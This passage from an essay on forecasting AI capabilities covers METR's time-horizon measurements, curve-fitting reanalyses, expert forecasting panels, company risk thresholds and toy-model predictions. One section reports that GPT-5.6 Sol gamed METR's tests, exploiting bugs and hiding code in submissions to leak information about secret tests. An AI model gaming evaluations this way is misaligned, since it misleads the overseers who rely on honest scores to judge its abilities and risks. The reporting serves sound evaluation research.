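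Some evidence supports using one slope for all models. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) reanalysed METR's results for 26 models and found that a curve with a shared slope predicted held-out results better than METR's separate slopes on 11 of 12 measures. A constant slope is therefore a reasonable approximation, but this result doesn't show that the slope should come from Opus 4.5.

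The shape of the curve also matters. The title of *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025) suggests an alternative: a model has the same chance of failing in each minute of a task. Success would then halve with each increase of h in task length, where h is the 50% horizon. The 80% horizon would be about a third of h, and average success would rise from 10% to 90% in 4.5 doublings of h. For Opus 4.5, the 80% horizon would be 93 minutes, far above METR's estimate of 27 minutes.

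Success on a single task can change much faster than the average across tasks. METR found that a GPT-5 agent always succeeded on about a third of tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and 3 hours, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Nguyen and Fithian found the same pattern across all the models. In 83% of cases, a model's repeated attempts at a task either all succeeded or all failed, whereas the shared-slope curve implies about 60% if attempts are independent.

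The average rises slowly because tasks that take people equally long differ widely in how hard they are for models. If the tasks became solvable at evenly spaced times, having a third of them in the mixed state would mean each takes about a third as long to change as the whole group. Forecasting when models will solve one particular eight-hour task therefore means predicting a fairly sudden change, unlike forecasting progress on eight-hour tasks in general.

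### New tasks, new horizons

In January, METR (2026) released Time Horizon 1.1, which has 228 tasks instead of 170 and more than twice as many that take eight hours or longer. The horizons of existing models changed:

| Model | Original tasks | Time Horizon 1.1 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (November 2023 version) | 8.5 minutes | 3.6 minutes |
| GPT-5 | 138 minutes | 214 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 289 minutes | 320 minutes |

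On the original tasks, the horizon grew 16-fold between GPT-4 and GPT-5, or four doublings. On the new ones it grew 59-fold, or almost six. METR attributes most of the changes in its estimates to the new tasks and to random variation between runs, and only a small share to its new testing software. (These figures predate a correction to the curve fitting that METR made in March.)

METR's estimate of the doubling time since 2024 fell from 109 days to 89. Its estimate since 2019 stayed at 196 days, partly because METR reused its old estimates for the earliest models. A horizon of 167 hours is five doublings from Opus 4.5's 320 minutes in late 2025, so it would arrive in mid-2028 at the 196-day rate and in early 2027 at the 89-day rate.

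Nguyen and Fithian give a reason to distrust short horizons in particular. They replaced the straight line between log human time and difficulty with a flexible curve, and found that the curve is nearly flat between 2 and 30 minutes. Tasks in that range are about equally hard for models, so a small gain in ability can move a model's horizon a long way. Going from 3 to 30 minutes takes a much smaller gain in ability than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases and look the same size on METR's chart.

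They also found that METR's published horizons almost exactly match a rescaled version of their own ability estimates (R² = 0.996). METR's chart may therefore track general ability on these tasks better than it tracks the number of hours.

The human times are also uncertain. METR measured them for only 5 of the 31 tasks that take eight hours or more, and estimated the rest. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, a reanalysis by ErnestScribbler (2026) on the forum LessWrong, allowed for this uncertainty in several ways, and the doubling time never changed by more than 10%. But a systematic error as large as the differences between people would make every horizon 2.3 times longer or shorter. A forecast of the growth rate is therefore safer than a forecast that a model will reach a specific horizon, such as 40 hours. The doubling time could also be wrong if METR gave harder tasks to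 stronger people, a possible bias that remains untested.

### Three horizons for GPT-5.6 Sol

In June, METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and detected more cheating than in any public model it had tested with the same standard software. Cheating here means exploiting a bug in the test or using a strategy that the task forbids. In one case, the model hid code in its intermediate submissions that revealed information about the secret tests. The horizon depended on what METR did with these attempts:

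| Cheating attempts | 50% horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures (METR's usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | Over 270 hours | Beyond the reliable range |

The highest figure is at least 24 times the lowest, a difference of more than four and a half doublings. Even at one doubling every 89 days, that gap is more than a year of progress. METR does not consider any of the three a robust measurement.

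Counting cheating as failure measures how often the model completes a task as instructed, while counting it as success measures how often the model gets a result that the scoring program accepts. The second measure may matter to someone worried about a model that ignores rules. Excluding attempts that involved cheating is closest to Harding and Sharadin's account of capability, in which an evaluator discards successes that didn't come from trying to do the task. But it leaves METR with no data on several of the long tasks that are most informative about a strong model, which is why that interval is so wide.

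METR warned in May that its measurements above 16 hours were unreliable because the latest models could do most of the tasks. Its newest update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), appeared in November. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises a report by MIT Technology Review, METR added much longer tasks and more open-ended ones, and some abilities continued to improve exponentially. Models did worse where the work required judgment. When METR asked them to design new AI evaluations, its staff found none of the designs useful.

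These judgment tasks bring METR's tests closer to real research, but a program can't score them the way it can check whether code runs. Only a person can judge whether an evaluation is useful, and different people may disagree, so a forecast about such tasks has to specify who the judges are.

Some forecasters use scores on a general ability index to estimate time horizons that METR has not measured. Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* describes a rule of thumb that five points on the Epoch index, which uses the method of Ho and colleagues, correspond to one doubling of the 80% horizon. Benjamin Todd of 80,000 Hours used Anthropic's version of the index to estimate that the best available models could complete tasks of 30 to 40 hours. That estimate is too far above 16 hours to be checked with Time Horizon 1.1.

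### Forecasting panels

Panels of forecasters answer questions with a fixed wording and a date. In spring 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked AI experts, superforecasters (people with strong forecasting records) and members of the public about METR's 80% horizon. The longest such horizon was 1.5 hours when the survey began. The institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) gives median predictions for the end of the year of 3.4 hours from experts, 3.5 from superforecasters and 3 from the public.

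The expert figure implies a doubling about every seven months, the trend Kwa and colleagues found a year earlier. On 8 May, before the survey closed, METR published an 80% horizon of 3 hours and 6 minutes for Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview. That passed the public's median and came within 18 minutes of the experts' median, more than seven months before the forecast date.

The same experts were much more cautious about the longer term. Their median date for an 80% horizon of eight hours was 2030, while the superforecasters' was 2028. Going from 1.5 to 8 hours takes 2.4 doublings, so reaching eight hours at the end of 2030 implies nearly two years per doubling. The medians alone don't show why the experts chose later dates. Some may have expected progress to slow. Others may have doubted that METR could measure such a model, which would probably have a 50% horizon of 32 to 48 hours if the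 usual ratio between 50% and 80% horizons held.

Other forecasts have also turned out too low. AI systems reached gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students, in July 2025. According to the Forecasting Research Institute, superforecasters had given this a probability of 2.3% and experts 8.6%, though one such event doesn't show that their probabilities are wrong in general. In early 2026, a METR researcher wrote in *I underestimated AI capabilities again* that software forecasts made a month earlier looked much too conservative. When those forecasts were made, extending the 2019–2025 trend implied a 50% horizon of just under 20 hours by the end of 2026.

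The panel also forecast artificial general intelligence (AGI), defined as a commercially available system that outperforms the 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most panellists would agree before 2100 that such a system exists, and a median year of 2050 if they do. Together these figures imply only about a 40% chance by 2050, though someone reading the headline "AGI by 2050" could easily assume 50%.

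The panel decides this question by vote. This avoids testing a system in every occupation, but it means the forecasters are predicting what other experts will believe. A footnote in the same publication instead describes the event as beating the top human performance on the vast majority of non-physical work tasks. The two descriptions could give different dates, because beating the best person is harder than beating the 90th percentile, while "the vast majority" of tasks is a looser requirement than 90% in every occupation.

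### Thresholds for dangerous abilities

AI companies publish thresholds at which they consider an ability dangerous enough to require stronger safeguards. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework has a "Critical" level for AI self-improvement, for example. A forecaster can predict when a model will cross such a threshold, but whether it has done so may depend on a judgment rather than a score.

METR concluded that GPT-5.6 Sol did not reach this level. It had no reliable time horizon for the model and relied instead on other benchmark scores from OpenAI and on the long-term trend in AI capabilities. That judgment may well have been right, but because it rests partly on the trend, it is a poor test of forecasts based on the same trend. OpenAI also had to approve the report before publication. METR says that the review was meant to protect confidential information and did not change any of the report's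 conclusions.

In November, METR published an 11-week investigation of Anthropic. Its main estimate, reported in the Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* (2026), was that Anthropic's models had improved 1.9 times as fast on the company's ability index since October 2025 as before (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR attributed most of the speed-up to AI. Zvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* quotes METR's Ajeya Cotra as saying that Anthropic seemed to have already crossed its own threshold for "dramatic acceleration" of its AI research. The same article says that the researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year.

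This outcome is harder to check than an Olympiad medal. If a threshold required progress to double, the interval would include values above and below it. Anthropic also had METR remove some of the findings behind its conclusions from the public report, so outsiders can't repeat the whole assessment. A forecaster who predicts a crossing needs to say whether the forecast will be resolved by the company's judgment, an outside evaluator's judgment or a published measurement.

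### Toy-model predictions beside forecasts

A toy model and a forecast can both seem to be about when an AI system will gain an ability, but they usually predict different things:

| Object | Horizontal axis | What resolves it | What stays fixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loss on one parity subtask | Parameters, data or training steps | The loss in a trained network | Subtasks, their frequencies and the scoring |
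| An attention pattern in a Pythia model | Training steps | Measurements on saved checkpoints | Training text, prompt and model design |
| METR's time horizon | Release date | METR's published estimate | The task suite and cheating rule, until METR changes them |
| Gold-medal level at the Mathematical Olympiad | Calendar date | Marks on the contest problems | The standard for a gold medal |
| AGI in the panel's question | Calendar year | Agreement among most panellists | The written definition |
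| A company's risk threshold | Date or model release | A judgment by the company or an evaluator | The threshold's wording, until the company revises it |

The results for the toy models in the first two rows don't depend on the date, so researchers can repeat the same training next year and expect a similar result. The forecasts allow for changes to the training data, model design and tools, because they predict whether anyone will reach the outcome by any method.

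### From a calendar date to an event

Suppose a forecaster wants to use the theory of quanta to predict when AI will do most of the eight-hour programming jobs at a software company. The forecaster would have to estimate the amount of training compute at a given date, and from that the skills a model learns, then the test items it can solve, then its score, and finally its success at work.

The amount of compute depends on what companies will pay for and can build. Even a perfect forecast of compute wouldn't be enough to predict ability, because the same compute yields different levels of ability over time. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause Anthropic's recent acceleration, so a formula fitted to the company's earlier models would have predicted too little progress even with the right compute figures.

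The parity theory does connect compute to the number of skills a network learns. With the theory's usual exponent of 0.4, a network can learn roughly 2.6 times as many skills with ten times as much compute. But a forecaster would also need to know how often each skill occurs in the training data, and developers can change that. Newsroom America notes that reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for successful attempts, has driven gains in coding and mathematics because programs can check the answers. Developers can give a model extensive practice at a skill that is rare in ordinary text, so a forecast based on the skill's frequency in that text would place it too late in the order of learning.

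Next, the forecaster needs to know which skills each item requires. No one has that list for a task like speeding up the trading program. METR uses human time as a substitute. This works well on average over its current tasks, but Nguyen and Fithian warn that nothing guarantees the same relation will hold for tasks longer than the current maximum of about 30 hours. The curve might flatten again, as it does between 2 and 30 minutes, or become much steeper.

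Combining results on individual items into a score is the easiest step, because the evaluators write the rules. They still have to decide whether to count successes achieved by cheating, how to weight groups of similar tasks, and which harness to use.

There is now some direct evidence for the last step, from the score to real work. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates how often its agents complete the company's own research tasks without help. Between March and October, success rose from 23% to 46% on tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on four-to-eight-hour tasks. Success also depended on the kind of work, at 79% for monitoring training runs and 25% for writing the code that runs finished models. By comparison, in May Mythos Preview had reached 80% on METR's tasks of about three hours.

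Naam uses data like these to argue that METR's chart badly overstates what models can do at work. He puts the 80% horizon at about 16 minutes on OpenAI's internal tasks, after adjusting for unclear instructions and faulty tools, and at 9 minutes on Google's. Horizons estimated from the Epoch index are 33 and 41 times longer, respectively.

Part of this gap comes from whose time the researchers measure. METR times skilled people who are new to the code. On a small set of METR's own programming problems, Kwa and colleagues found that contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the people who maintained the code. If OpenAI rates its tasks by how long its own staff would need, that alone could reduce the 33-fold gap to between twofold and sevenfold. The rest could come from messier work, since Kwa and colleagues also found that models did worse on messier tasks of the same length. Naam's stronger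 point is that the 80% horizon on OpenAI's real tasks lengthened much more slowly between June and October than METR's trend would predict, which a constant difference between contractors and staff can't explain.

### Why researchers and forecasters choose different objects

Toy-model researchers hold the data and scoring fixed because they want to find causes. If a company changes its data, model size and prompts all at once, a jump in the score could come from any of them. In the linear-map experiment, the long plateau disappeared when Baherwani and colleagues directed attention to the correct inputs. Forecasters can't run an experiment like that on a trend over time. Nguyen and Fithian point out that a model's release date isn't used to estimate its horizon, so the exponential growth is an observed pattern that the statistical model doesn't explain. The method gives no way to predict when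 the growth will speed up or stop.

Forecasters choose outcomes that people can check whatever methods developers use. They could ask whether an AI would win Olympiad gold before anyone had trained the winning systems, and the answer didn't depend on how those systems worked. A forecast that a new model will contain a certain circuit would be almost impossible for outsiders to check if the company kept the weights secret. It might also become irrelevant if developers adopted a design without attention heads. A government preparing for automated hacking needs to know when it will be possible, even if nobody can explain which skills make it possible.

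Researchers could begin to connect skills to tasks by studying METR's results task by task. They could group tasks that different models become able to solve at about the same point, then look for a skill the tasks share, such as recovering after a failed step. To test their guess, they could train a weaker model on that skill using unrelated problems. If the model then improved on that group of tasks but not on others of the same length, that would be evidence that the skill and the tasks are linked. They could then measure how the skill improves with training and predict when a later model will solve the rest of the group.
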